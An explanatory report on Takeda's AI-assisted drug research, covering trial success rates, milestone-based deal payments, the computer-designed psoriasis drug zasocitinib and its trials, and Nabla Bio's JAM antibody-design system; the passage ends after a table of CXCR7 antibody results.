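# Takeda's use of AI in drug research, from the Nabla Bio agreement to the Iambic agreement

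## How drugs are discovered and how research partnerships are paid

Takeda, a Japanese pharmaceutical company, is bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into every stage of its search for new drugs. It dates from 1781 and is the country's largest drugmaker, according to The Pharma Letter's *Takeda entering a new era and transforming for growth acceleration* (2026). It employs about 50,000 people across some 80 countries and regions, according to its *2026 Annual Integrated Report* (2026). Takeda's *Quarterly Financial Report For the Quarter Ended March 31, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of ¥4,505.7 billion (about $28 billion) for the year to March 2026, and research and development spending of ¥675.9 billion, or 15% of revenue. The largest part of that spending goes to three areas: oncology, neuroscience, and gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease. Takeda publishes no breakdown by area or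 trial stage, so outsiders cannot tell from its accounts how much it spends on AI.

Two agreements with US companies are central to the plan. In October 2025 Takeda extended its work with Nabla Bio, whose models design protein drugs, and in February 2026 it signed with Iambic, whose models design small molecules. Both partners work on early drug research, before any patient takes the drug. Most of the money in both agreements depends on events years later.

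### From target to approval

Drug research starts with a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Biologists pick a target that genetic or biochemical evidence links to a disease, then try to confirm that changing its activity would help patients. Researchers next look for hits, which are molecules that bind the target. Chemists refine the hits in two stages, hit-to-lead and lead optimisation, which *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation* describes as repeated attempts to improve binding, selectivity, solubility and behaviour in the body.

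Hits are rare. In one screen against the kappa opioid receptor, a protein on nerve cells, only 51 of 284,220 compounds were active. That hit rate is 0.018%, and most large screens have rates well below 1%, according to *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery*.

At the end of optimisation, the team picks one compound as the candidate. It tests the candidate's safety in animals, works out how to manufacture it and, in the United States, files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first human trial. Three phases of trials follow. The trial sizes below come from a review of drug development by van Puffelen, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Trained Immunity*. The success rates come from Chancellor's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), an analysis by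 the data company Citeline of 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023.

| Stage | Usual number of participants | Main question | Share that moves on | Left from 1,000 that entered Phase I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | Is the drug safe, and at what dose? | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | Several hundred | Does it help patients? | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 300–3,000 | How does it compare with current treatment? | 55.0% | 73 |
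| Regulator's review | None | Do the data justify approval? | 91.8% | 67 |

A drug takes about 14 years to go from first idea to launch, according to the average that Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) cite in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*. Eight to ten of those years fall between the first human trial and approval. The earlier work, which design models can shorten directly, takes roughly four to six years. The clinical period is not getting shorter. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports a median of 10 years in 2025, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) gives figures from the same research of 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024. Much of the delay comes from slow enrolment and the gaps between trials, which a better molecule does little to reduce.

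Chancellor's overall success rate of 6.7% is lower than large companies' own rates partly because it counts each pairing of a drug with a disease as a separate programme. A drug that works in psoriasis but fails in two other diseases therefore adds one success and two failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each active ingredient once and checked whether it ever won a first US approval. They found an average success rate of 14.3% across 18 large companies between 2006 and 2022. Takeda's rate was 16.1%, or 10 approvals from 62 ingredients, and two fewer approvals would have put it below the average. Takeda's *Business Report* (2026) cites an older industry figure, 7.9% for 2011 to 2020, as evidence that drug development is inefficient.

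A drug's chance of approval also depends on the disease. Chancellor puts the chance from Phase I at 4.7% in oncology and 5.3% in neurology, both below average, and at 9.3% for autoimmune and immunological disease. Two of Takeda's three research areas are therefore among those where approval is less likely.

Phase II is the hardest stage across all disease areas combined. Many drugs fail there because they work as designed but patients do not get better, which usually means that the target was a poor choice. A better-designed molecule cannot fix that. Early clinical results for AI-enabled programmes are consistent with this explanation. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for such programmes at small companies over the latest three years, well above the rate for comparable programmes without AI. In Phase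 II, the two groups did about equally well. The largest share of the AI-enabled programmes had used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target.

If the 75% Phase I pass rate held across the industry and the later rates stayed at Chancellor's averages, the chance of approval from Phase I would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a large gain, but the cohort is small, and a high Phase I pass rate can come from good molecules or from an undemanding trial. Chancellor found that the industry's Phase I rate fell from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, and attributes the fall largely to companies enrolling patients earlier, looking for signs of benefit and stopping weak drugs sooner.

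### Small molecules and protein drugs

Chemists make a small molecule through a series of reactions, and it usually has a few dozen atoms. A protein drug, also called a biologic, can be hundreds of times heavier. Manufacturers put the gene for it into living cells, grow the cells in tanks and purify the protein the cells produce. Many protein drugs are antibodies, Y-shaped proteins of the kind the immune system uses to recognise invaders.

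A drug's molecular size determines how patients take it. The gut digests proteins, so patients receive most protein drugs by injection or infusion. An antibody can last for weeks in the blood, which allows long gaps between doses. Takeda's best-known antibody, Entyvio (vedolizumab) for inflammatory bowel disease, comes as an infusion and as an injection under the skin. Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, a small molecule, is a once-daily pill.

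Size also limits which targets a drug can reach. Van Puffelen and colleagues give the example of enzymes in the cell nucleus that control which genes are active. An experimental inhibitor of one such enzyme weighs about 400 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs one) and dissolves in fat, so it passes through the cell's outer membrane and the membrane around the nucleus. Some proteins lighter than 40,000 daltons can get through the pores of the nucleus, but getting into the cell first is harder. A full antibody weighs about 150,000 daltons, so antibodies act mainly on targets outside cells or on cell surfaces.

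Small molecules can work both inside and outside cells, but they generally need a pocket in the target to bind to. The broad, flat surface where two proteins meet may have no pocket, but an antibody can still bind there. Antibodies also tend to be more selective, while a small molecule that fits one pocket may fit similar pockets in other proteins and cause side effects. The choice of target often determines the type of drug before design work begins, so a company that wants to pursue all kinds of targets needs design tools for both small molecules and antibodies.

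Small molecules remain the larger group. They made up 62% of Phase I trials in 2025, down from 72% in 2016, though their share among larger companies has grown since 2022, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Protein drugs are more likely to be approved once trials begin. CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020* puts the chance of approval at 9.1% for biologics and 5.7% for conventional small molecules. Companies use the two types against different targets and in different diseases, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of switching from one type to the other.

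### The design-make-test-analyze cycle

Between the first hit and the candidate, a team works in rounds that the industry calls design-make-test-analyze cycles. In each round, the team designs a set of compounds, makes them, tests them in the laboratory and analyzes the results to decide what to design next. Many rounds are necessary because improving one property can worsen another. A change that makes a small molecule bind more tightly may leave it too insoluble to absorb, or may make it block a protein in the heart. For protein drugs, binding can conflict with developability, meaning how well the protein can be made, stored and injected. An antibody that binds its target tightly is of little use if it clumps in the vial.

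Two kinds of model can help at different points in the cycle. A predictive model estimates a property of a given molecule, such as how strongly it binds. A generative model produces new molecules that may meet a given set of requirements.

**Design** is the stage with the most room for AI. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of drug-like molecules of up to 30 atoms at between 10^20 and 10^24, far more than any laboratory could test. The paper covers drugs that bind RNA, but the computing tasks it lists are much the same for protein targets. One model finds the part of the target where a drug could bind. Another places the molecule in that site to predict the protein–ligand complex, the three-dimensional arrangement of the two. A scoring model then estimates how well they fit. Some models skip the structure and predict binding directly from the molecule's chemical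 formula and earlier test results. A generative model can also propose the molecules, which predictive models then filter.

The **make** step is slower to change because people or machines still have to carry out the reactions or grow the cells. Models can suggest a synthesis route and flag designs that would be hard to produce. Takeda says it also uses "virtual experiments" later, when the team turns to manufacturing, to predict a drug's stability, its impurities and how a formulation will perform.

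The **test** stage depends more on robots than on models. On its undated recruitment page *Labs of Tomorrow*, Takeda describes using automated cell tests and high-throughput mass spectrometry, a method that identifies molecules by their mass, to screen more compounds earlier. A model can still reduce the work by picking the experiments that would be most informative.

In the **analyze** step, the new measurements, including the failures, go back into the models, which should improve the next round's predictions. Takeda hopes to join its AI and robotics groups in a "closed-loop" system of this kind. This feedback matters because a predictive model is least reliable on molecules unlike those in its training data, and a new drug is often such a molecule.

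A model can save time by shortening each round or reducing the number of rounds needed. If a programme needs twenty rounds of six weeks each, halving the number of rounds would save 60 weeks, a little over a year, from a process that takes about 14 years. A drug candidate that is less likely to fail in trials would be more valuable, but a company cannot know that it has one until the trials are over.

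### What a partnership pays, and when

Large drugmakers buy much of their research from outside. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 65% of the new drugs major companies got through FDA approval between 2015 and 2021 came from outside those companies, mostly from biotechnology firms. The large company often buys a finished candidate or the whole firm. In a research partnership, it instead pays the smaller firm to look for drugs that do not exist yet. Neither side knows what the search will produce, so they spread the payments over time.

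The smaller firm receives the upfront payment on signing and keeps it whatever the research later produces. Research funding covers that firm's staff and experiments during the work. Success-based payments, or milestones, are due only when a programme reaches an agreed point, such as the choice of a candidate, the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of annual sales. Royalties are a percentage of a drug's sales, usually paid for as long as its patents last. The Nabla Bio and Iambic agreements both combine payments of these kinds.

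When companies announce such a deal, they usually lead with the largest total it could pay. This total assumes that every programme succeeds at every step and that each drug sells well enough to trigger the sales milestones. It normally excludes royalties, which have no fixed ceiling. People in the industry call these totals "biobucks" to distinguish them from money actually paid.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a programme has $500 million in milestones: $5 million at the start of Phase I, $15 million at the start of Phase II, $40 million at the start of Phase III, $100 million on approval and $340 million for sales. If the drug enters Phase I and every approved drug reaches every sales target, which are generous assumptions, the average payout at Chancellor's success rates is about $47 million, or 9% of the headline figure. Nearly half of that average comes from the sales milestones,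 which most approved drugs would not earn in full. Delay reduces the value further, because at a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents today. Many programmes also end before Phase I, and then almost none of the $500 million falls due.

Schuhmacher and colleagues found a higher success rate for large companies, but even at that rate, about six in seven drugs would not reach the approval payment or any payment after it.

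Milestone payments depend on business decisions as well as scientific results. The larger company normally controls the drug once trials begin, and it can stop a programme that is working. Chancellor names weak market prospects as a leading reason why companies drop drugs. A partner can therefore deliver a sound molecule and still lose the later payments because a competitor reached the market first or the buyer changed its priorities. This makes the upfront payment and research funding a better measure of the buyer's commitment than the headline total, although companies often disclose them only as a range or not at all.

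## 2022 to mid-2025: the purchase of zasocitinib and the first work with Nabla Bio

Takeda acquired zasocitinib, an experimental psoriasis pill, by buying Nimbus Lakshmi, the subsidiary of the US company Nimbus Therapeutics that owned the drug. The companies announced the deal on 13 December 2022 and completed it on 8 February 2023, after the US Federal Trade Commission cleared it (Takeda, 2023). Takeda changed the drug's code from Nimbus's NDI-034858 to TAK-279.

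Takeda agreed to pay $4 billion upfront, plus $1 billion if annual net sales reach $4 billion and another $1 billion if they reach $5 billion, according to its stock exchange filing. The trade publication BioPharma Dive ranked the upfront payment among the largest in recent years for a single drug. It was more than double what Bristol Myers Squibb, Merck and AstraZeneca had paid in large cancer deals.

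Two thirds of the maximum price was certain because Takeda was buying a finished candidate that had already worked in patients. The drug had passed the stage at which most drugs fail when Takeda bought it. At the end of November 2022, Nimbus had reported positive results from a Phase 2b psoriasis trial that compared doses in 259 patients.

The remaining $2 billion is much less certain. Zasocitinib's closest rival is Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), a pill that acts on the same target and went on sale in 2022. It had worldwide sales of $291 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Zasocitinib would have to sell almost 14 times as much to trigger the first payment, though some analysts think it could.

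### What TYK2 does and why selectivity matters

Zasocitinib blocks the enzyme tyrosine kinase 2 (TYK2). Kinases change the activity of other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. TYK2, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3 make up the Janus kinase family. They work in pairs on the inner ends of receptors that cross the cell's outer membrane.

*From Convenience to Clinical Efficacy* (Andrzejczak, Sternak and colleagues, 2026) describes how a signal passes through such a pair. An immune signalling protein binds the outer end of the receptor, and the two kinases inside the cell activate each other. They then attach phosphate groups to proteins called STATs, which move into the nucleus and switch on genes. TYK2 and JAK2 together relay the signal from interleukin-23 (IL-23), which sustains a group of immune cells that make skin cells multiply too fast, causing the raised, scaly patches of plaque psoriasis.

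The evidence for TYK2 as a target was unusually good. Antibodies that block IL-23 outside the cell already treat psoriasis. People born with gene variants that weaken TYK2 also have a much lower risk of psoriasis and other immune diseases, and Andrzejczak and colleagues report no higher risk of viral infection or cancer among them. A poor choice of target was therefore unlikely to make zasocitinib fail in psoriasis. Its success there is weak evidence of how well the same design methods would work against an unproven target.

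It was difficult to block TYK2 without blocking the other three kinases, which have wider roles. Pairs of JAK2, for example, relay signals from the growth factors that control blood-cell production. Approved drugs that block JAK1, JAK2 or JAK3 have safety problems, including blood clots and effects on the heart. Those drugs bind the catalytic domain, JH1, the part of the enzyme that attaches the phosphate. The binding site there is almost identical in all four kinases.

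Each kinase also has a regulatory domain, JH2, and the four differ more in this region. A drug that binds JH2 in TYK2 can hold the whole enzyme in its inactive shape. Chemists call this allosteric inhibition, because the drug acts away from the active site. Both zasocitinib and Sotyktu work this way.

A difference in one amino acid accounts for much of zasocitinib's selectivity for TYK2 over JAK1. TYK2 has alanine at a position where JAK1 has the bulkier isoleucine, according to *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for ulcerative colitis. Only nine other kinases have alanine there, according to *Probing Allosteric Kinase Modulators as Next Game-Changers in Fighting Neurodegeneration*. The smaller alanine leaves extra space, so a drug with a group that fits that space can bind TYK2 tightly but fit most other kinases badly.

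The dissociation constant, Kd, is the concentration at which a drug occupies half of its target, so a lower Kd means tighter binding. Schrödinger, the US software company that helped to design zasocitinib, reported in *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* (2024) that the drug has a Kd of 0.0038 nanomolar for TYK2's JH2 domain and 5,000 nanomolar for JAK1's. The ratio is about 1.3 million, in line with Takeda's statement that the drug is more than a million times as selective for TYK2.

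That ratio comes from tests on isolated pieces of protein. In human blood cells, 8.4 nanomolar of the drug halved a signal that depends on TYK2, while 50,000 nanomolar did not halve one that depends on JAK2. The margin in cells is therefore at least about 6,000-fold, which is still very wide, and it is a better guide to what happens in a patient than the ratio from isolated protein.

### How Nimbus and Schrödinger found the drug

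Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, co-founded Nimbus in 2009 with the investor Bruce Booth to discover drugs with Schrödinger's software. The most detailed accounts of the TYK2 project come from Schrödinger, which sells that software and has an interest in crediting it. According to *Selective TYK2 Inhibition*, an article in Schrödinger's publication Extrapolations, TYK2 met Nimbus's criteria for a target in 2011. Schrödinger's case study dates the joint work on it to 2016.

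The main tool was free energy perturbation, a way to calculate how a small change to a molecule affects its binding. Suppose a chemist has compound A and wants to know whether compound B, which differs by a few atoms, would bind more tightly. The program simulates the gradual conversion of A into B twice, once in the protein's pocket and once in water. Each simulation gives a change in free energy, a measure of how stable the system is, and the difference between them predicts the difference in binding:

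ΔΔG = ΔG(A→B in the protein) − ΔG(A→B in water)

If ΔΔG is negative, B should bind more tightly than A. At room temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold change in Kd, so the calculation has to be precise to be useful. The team ran the same comparison in the pockets of TYK2's relatives to predict selectivity. It also used a related calculation to predict how well each compound would dissolve.

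These simulations calculate the forces between atoms from equations, and they are slow. Farid told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that one property takes about a day to compute on one processor. The project assessed more than 13,000 compounds by free energy perturbation. At that speed, one processor would take about 36 years to compute a single property for all of them, so the team rented cloud computers to run many calculations at once. Schrödinger estimates that assessing the same compounds by experiment would have taken more than five years.

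The team first targeted JH1, the site that all four kinases share. It took 4,000 designs that had passed faster filters, scored them for potency, selectivity and solubility, and made 46. Nine met all the project's criteria in the laboratory. The resulting candidate was highly selective against JAK2 but only moderately so against JAK1 and JAK3. It was a different compound from zasocitinib, so these figures do not describe zasocitinib's discovery.

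Around the same time, Bristol Myers Squibb scientists published evidence that drugs could block TYK2 very selectively through JH2. Nimbus and Schrödinger dropped their candidate and started again, this time targeting JH2.

The team looked for a new starting point by designing new molecular cores and scoring them by free energy perturbation. Two bound well but had problems with how the body would absorb or process them. The team also screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds against models of JH2 based on crystal structures, using docking software, which places each molecule in a pocket and scores the fit. The screen yielded three classes of hit. The team chose one, a pyrazolo-pyrimidine, because its shape and electronic properties resembled those of a core that Bristol Myers Squibb had published.

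According to Schrödinger, the JH2 search found several families of compounds that bound very tightly in three months. The team then varied the chosen core. They used quick models to remove compounds that were unlikely to cross cell membranes or had other unsuitable properties, and free energy perturbation to rank the rest by their predicted binding to JH2 and to other parts of the kinase family. Chemists made and tested the best designs. Within two years of the switch to JH2, the team had chosen the compound that became zasocitinib. In a test against 631 kinases at 1,000 nanomolar, it inhibited only one by more than half.

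Bristol Myers Squibb used more conventional methods to find Sotyktu, which binds to the same site. Its chemists found a starting compound by laboratory screening, then added a methyl group that fitted the space beside TYK2's alanine and made the compound much more selective. They also replaced some hydrogen atoms with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the drug's breakdown in the body. Sotyktu was on the market before Takeda bought zasocitinib. A company could therefore find a selective TYK2 drug without large-scale simulation. Nimbus's search also depended partly on what Bristol Myers Squibb had already published.

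### Whether zasocitinib is an "AI drug"

*Advancing therapeutic frontiers* calls zasocitinib "AI-designed", and Takeda has encouraged the description. Graham Heap, who leads Takeda's zasocitinib programme, told Dermatology Times that AI let researchers design and screen far more compounds. The drug's developers, however, credit a different kind of computing.

| Step | What the team did | Type of work |
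|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and site | Used genetic evidence and Bristol Myers Squibb's findings on JH2 | Biology |
| Finding starting compounds | Docked 2.4 million compounds and scored new cores | Mostly physics-based calculation |
| Choosing the core | Compared the hits with a published core | Chemists' judgement |
| Early filtering | Estimated permeability and other properties with quick models | Computer models of an unspecified type |
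| Ranking the designs | Ran free energy perturbation | Physics simulation |
| Confirming the results | Made compounds and measured their effects | Ordinary chemistry and biology |

Neither of Schrödinger's accounts mentions a machine-learning step. The abstract of the 2023 discovery paper by Leit, Greenwood and colleagues, available on the drug's crystal structure page at RCSB PDB, a public archive of protein structures, also credits free energy perturbation and physics-based predictions. Some of the quick filters may have used statistical models fitted to earlier measurements, but there is no sign that a generative model proposed the molecule or that machine learning guided the main choices.

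Zasocitinib can therefore fairly be called "computer-designed", but it is "AI-designed" only if AI includes physics simulation. Schrödinger does use machine learning in other work, partly because its simulations are slow. Nabla Bio and Iambic rely on models that learn from data, so a good result for zasocitinib does not test their models.

Zasocitinib's overall development has not been unusually fast. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, about 16 years will have passed since Nimbus identified the target, or 11 since the joint work that Schrödinger dates to 2016. The industry average is about 14 years. Simulation probably shortened the search for a candidate, but the later trials took years.

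### The Phase 3 trials

Takeda ran two Phase 3 trials, LATITUDE 3001 and 3002, in adults with moderate-to-severe plaque psoriasis. They enrolled 693 and 1,108 people across 21 countries. Each trial randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or the older pill apremilast, which has modest effects. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The main comparison was between zasocitinib and placebo after 16 weeks.

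Doctors rated the skin on two scales. On the static Physician Global Assessment, a score of 0 or 1 means clear or almost clear skin. The Psoriasis Area and Severity Index (PASI) combines how much skin the disease covers with how severe it is. PASI 75 means the score improved by at least 75%, and PASI 100 means completely clear skin.

About 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin at week 16, according to results Takeda (2026) published in May. The figures were 71.4% in the first trial and 69.2% in the second, compared with 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast and 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo. By week 4 of the second trial, 16.8% of patients on zasocitinib had already reached PASI 75, compared with 4.3% on placebo.

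A third trial, LATITUDE Atlas, compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu. According to Takeda Canada's *Takeda's Zasocitinib Achieved Significantly Greater Complete Skin Clearance Than Deucravacitinib* (2026), it enrolled 606 people in eight countries, who took either 30 mg of zasocitinib or 6 mg of Sotyktu once a day for 16 weeks. It was also randomised and double-blind, and its main measure was the more demanding PASI 100. Gardner (2026) reported on 11 June 2026 that zasocitinib had beaten Sotyktu, in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Takeda gave fuller figures at a dermatology congress in September, as Campbell (2026) reported in *EADV 2026*.

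The table shows the share of patients with completely clear skin at week 16 in each of the three trials. A dash means the trial did not include the treatment.

| Trial | Patients enrolled | Zasocitinib | Sotyktu | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATITUDE 3001 | 693 | 33.4% | – | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| LATITUDE 3002 | 1,108 | 25.2% | – | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| LATITUDE Atlas | 606 | 36.5% | 13.9% | – | – |

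For every four or five patients treated in the Atlas trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin of about one more than Sotyktu did. Zasocitinib's clearance rate ranged from 25% to 37% across the three trials, so a direct comparison is more reliable than comparing separate trials by different companies. When Takeda bought the drug, nobody had shown in patients that it was better than Sotyktu. The Atlas result is good evidence that it is, at least for clearing skin over 16 weeks.

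The reason for the difference is less certain. Linda Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, credits zasocitinib's greater selectivity and its longer blockade of IL-23 (Stein Gold, 2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*). Selectivity alone should mainly reduce side effects, but it could also improve results indirectly by letting patients take enough of the drug to block TYK2 all day without affecting the other kinases. The trial compared one dose of each drug, so it cannot separate the effect of the molecule from that of the dose.

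The safety results so far do not show a clear benefit from the extra selectivity. pharmaphorum describes zasocitinib and Sotyktu as similarly tolerable in the Atlas trial. In the two larger trials, 62.1% of patients on zasocitinib had an adverse event by week 16, compared with 50.5% on apremilast and 46.9% on placebo. The most common were nose and throat infections and acne. Serious events affected 3.0% of patients on zasocitinib, 1.5% on apremilast and under 1% on placebo. Takeda considers the drug generally well tolerated and found no new safety concerns, but its May announcement did not list the serious events by type. Sixteen weeks is too short to judge the risk of rare problems such as blood clots.

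Some evidence suggests that the benefit lasts. In the second trial, more than 90% of patients who had responded by week 40 and stayed on zasocitinib still had that response at week 60. That figure excludes patients who had not responded by week 40, so it does not measure the share of all patients starting the drug who will do well for a year.

As of December 2026, the FDA is still reviewing zasocitinib. It granted the drug a priority review, which is faster than a standard one, and should decide by mid-March 2027. European regulators were also reviewing it at the end of September. Takeda is running Phase 3 trials in psoriatic arthritis and Phase 2 trials in Crohn's disease, ulcerative colitis, vitiligo and hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. The ulcerative colitis trial, with 207 participants, should finish in August 2027. These trials will test whether blocking TYK2 helps in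 diseases where it is less established as a target.

### The first work with Nabla Bio, and BridGene

Takeda also began working with Nabla Bio in 2022, the year it agreed to buy zasocitinib. That start date comes from Nabla. Some reports give 2024 instead, probably because the work became public that year, when Nabla named Takeda as a partner while announcing new funding. The October 2025 agreement was therefore the companies' second, and it followed about three years of joint work.

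The first collaboration was on protein drugs, and Nabla's work for Takeda has included repairing an existing antibody. The companies have published little else about this period, so outsiders cannot compare Nabla's early designs with what Takeda's own scientists could have produced.

In February 2025 Takeda made an agreement with BridGene Biosciences, a California company that looks for small molecules against targets that are hard to drug. BridGene relies mainly on laboratory screening. It exposes living cells to small molecules, then uses mass spectrometry to identify the proteins the molecules have attached to. This can reveal binding sites on proteins with no obvious pocket. Such sites could be hard for a design model to find from the protein's structure alone.

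## October 2025: the second Nabla Bio agreement and how its model designs proteins

Takeda and Nabla Bio announced their second agreement on 14 October 2025. Nabla will receive upfront payments and research funding totalling "double-digit millions" of dollars and may earn more than $1 billion in success-based payments, according to Nabla Bio's announcement (2025). Over several years, Nabla will apply its design system, the Joint Atomic Model (JAM), across Takeda's early-stage programmes.

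The work includes designing antibodies for several targets in parallel and finding antibodies for targets where other methods have failed. It also includes multispecifics (protein drugs that bind two or more different targets at once) and other custom proteins. Chris Arendt, Takeda's chief scientific officer, said Nabla would help design and optimise proteins, so some projects may start from a protein that Takeda already has.

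"Double-digit millions" means between $10 million and $99 million. If the success-based payments came to $1 billion, the money Nabla can count on would be at most 9% of the total. In the zasocitinib purchase, that share was two thirds. BioSpace's *Takeda Makes $1B+ AI Bet With Nabla to Build Out Early Pipeline* calls the deal "back-heavy". It also treats the double-digit millions as an immediate payment, but Nabla's figure includes research funding, so the payment on signing was smaller. Even $99 million is about 2% of Takeda's research and development spending for one year.

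Neither company has said how many programmes the agreement covers, which targets they involve, or whether Nabla may train JAM on the results. Training rights could be valuable to Nabla because it improves its models with laboratory data.

Surge Biswas, Nabla's chief executive, told Reuters that the company works on "the most pressing problems" in Takeda's discovery portfolio at any given time (Choudhury, 2025, *Surge Biswas's Nabla Bio Inks Deal with Takeda Pharmaceutical*). That sounds more like an ongoing service than a fixed list of projects. Nabla takes three to four weeks to get from design to laboratory test, which it calls "probably the fastest feedback loop in the industry". The claim to be the fastest is hard to check, but Nabla's later experiments are consistent with three to four weeks.

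Biswas and Frances Anastassacos founded Nabla in 2020, after developing its technology in George Church's laboratory at Harvard, according to BioCentury's *Nabla* (2026). In 2024, the company had no plans to run its own trials. "It seems almost selfish at this point to develop our own drugs," Biswas told Endpoints News that year. Under that policy, Takeda and Nabla's other partners decide whether a JAM design reaches patients.

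### How JAM designs an antibody

An antibody binds its target with loops at the tips of its two arms. Each tip has six loops, three on a heavy protein chain and three on a light one. The patch of the target that the loops touch is called the epitope. Depending on where the epitope is on a receptor, an antibody may block the receptor, activate it or do nothing.

Companies usually find antibodies by immunising animals or by screening libraries of billions of variants. According to Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025), both methods often return antibodies against only one or two dominant patches, or epitopes, of the target. In de novo design, a model instead proposes a new antibody for a chosen epitope, without starting from an antibody that already binds there.

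Nabla Bio's *De novo design of hundreds of functional GPCR-targeting antibodies* (2025) gives the fullest account of how JAM does this:

1. A scientist enters what is known about the target, meaning its amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or both, and marks the epitope. The antibody's sequence and structure start out blank, or partly blank.
2. A generative model, the Generator, fills in the blanks. It produces the antibody's sequence together with the position of each atom in the antibody and the target.
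3. A second model, the Filter, scores each result for how likely the two proteins are to bind in the laboratory.
4. The designs with the best scores go into another round of computation or on to the laboratory.

JAM can use the same procedure to fill other gaps. For example, if it is given the outer parts of a membrane protein, it can design a new base to hold them in place. It can also propose variants of an antibody that already works.

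JAM-2, the current version, designs all the loops from scratch, along with a few neighbouring amino acids that touch the target. The rest can keep a standard framework, which should make the antibody easier to manufacture and less foreign to the patient's immune system.

Nabla trained the Generator and the Filter in two stages. It first used public databases of protein sequences and structures, including structures that other models had predicted. It then adjusted both using results from more than 70 rounds of its own experiments. Each round measured how well cells produced 10,000 to 100,000 designed proteins and how well those proteins bound, for a total of roughly 700,000 to 7 million designs. Many of the designs presumably failed, which is useful because public structure databases contain few examples of proteins that do not bind.

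### What more computation adds

JAM works in repeated rounds before anyone makes a protein. In each round, it generates a batch of antibody–target complexes, scores them and keeps the best for further refinement. Nabla calls this "introspection" and compares it to a language model reasoning for longer before it answers.

Nabla first measured the effect on a fragment of the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. After six rounds, 2.2% of the designs bound the fragment at nanomolar concentrations, 22 times the rate after one round. The improvement had not levelled off by the sixth round.

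Nabla Bio's blog post *Test-Time Scaling Unlocks a Leap Forward in De Novo Antibody Design* (2025) describes the success rates as 20 to 70 times higher than those of "previous methods". In the technical report, however, the baseline is JAM with fewer rounds, so the figure measures the gain from extra computation and does not show how JAM compares with competing methods.

Introspection is a longer search, and it can help only to the extent that the Filter's scores predict real binding. If the Filter overrates a certain type of design, more rounds will select more of that type. Nabla says it checked the scores against its own measurements on unrelated targets and found that the scores predicted binding.

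Outsiders cannot repeat that check because Nabla withholds the details of its method "for commercial reasons". Its reports describe the laboratory work closely but leave out the design and size of the neural networks, the number of candidates in each round and the cost of the computation. They also do not explain what changed inside the model between JAM and JAM-2.

### The first JAM and the membrane proteins

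Nabla introduced JAM in November 2024 with results for eight targets, one of which it did not name. Nabla Bio's *De novo antibody design is here* (2024) reports that the best designs had dissociation constants (Kd) in the single- or double-digit nanomolar range. One antibody against SARS-CoV-2 halved infection by a harmless stand-in for the virus at a concentration of 0.65 nanomolar. Nabla acknowledged that the binding strength was typical of a starting point for a drug and that the sequences were less human-like than those of fully human antibodies.

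Two of the eight targets were multipass membrane proteins, which cross the cell's outer membrane more than once. The results for these two are relevant to the "challenging targets" in Takeda's agreement. One was claudin-4, which is present on some ovarian cancer cells. Three designs were more than 100-fold selective for it over three close relatives. The other was CXCR7, a G protein-coupled receptor (GPCR).

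GPCRs pass signals from outside the cell to the inside. More than a third of FDA-approved drugs act on them, but almost all of those drugs are small molecules or peptides. Antibodies that target GPCRs have been much harder to find. Only a small part of the receptor is exposed outside the cell, the most useful site is often a deep pocket, and the protein is difficult to keep in its natural shape outside the membrane.

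Nabla's early approach was to redesign the target receptor. JAM kept the receptor's outer parts and replaced the section inside the membrane with a stable, water-soluble base. Scientists could then screen thousands of antibodies against this version and test the hits on real cells. Owl Posting's *Better antibodies by engineering targets, not engineering antibodies (Nabla Bio)* argues that this ability distinguished Nabla from other antibody companies.

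In its first attempt on CXCR7, Nabla tested 20,000 designs and found only one that bound the receptor, and that one had poor developability. In May 2025 it reported a second attempt with more introspection, which also covered CXCR4, a related receptor that responds to the same natural signalling protein. JAM-2 followed in November. Nabla has tested all three systems on CXCR7, so the results for this receptor show the technology's progress most clearly.

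| System | Designs tested | Method | Share that bound CXCR7 on cells | Tightest Kd (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAM, one round (2024) | 20,000 | Soluble stand-in, then cells | 0.005% (one design) | 21.8 |
| JAM, six rounds (May 2025) | 107,355 | Soluble stand-in, then cells | At least 0.32% (estimate) | 2 |
| JAM-2 (November 2025) | 728 | Directly on cells | 3.8% (28 designs) | 23 |

The 0.32% is an estimate because Nabla tested only a sample of the hits on cells. Of the six-round designs, 0.49% bound the stand-in, and 65% of the hits tested on cells also bound the real receptor. Multiplying the two gives 0.32%. This is a minimum because the stand-in may have missed some designs that would bind the real receptor.

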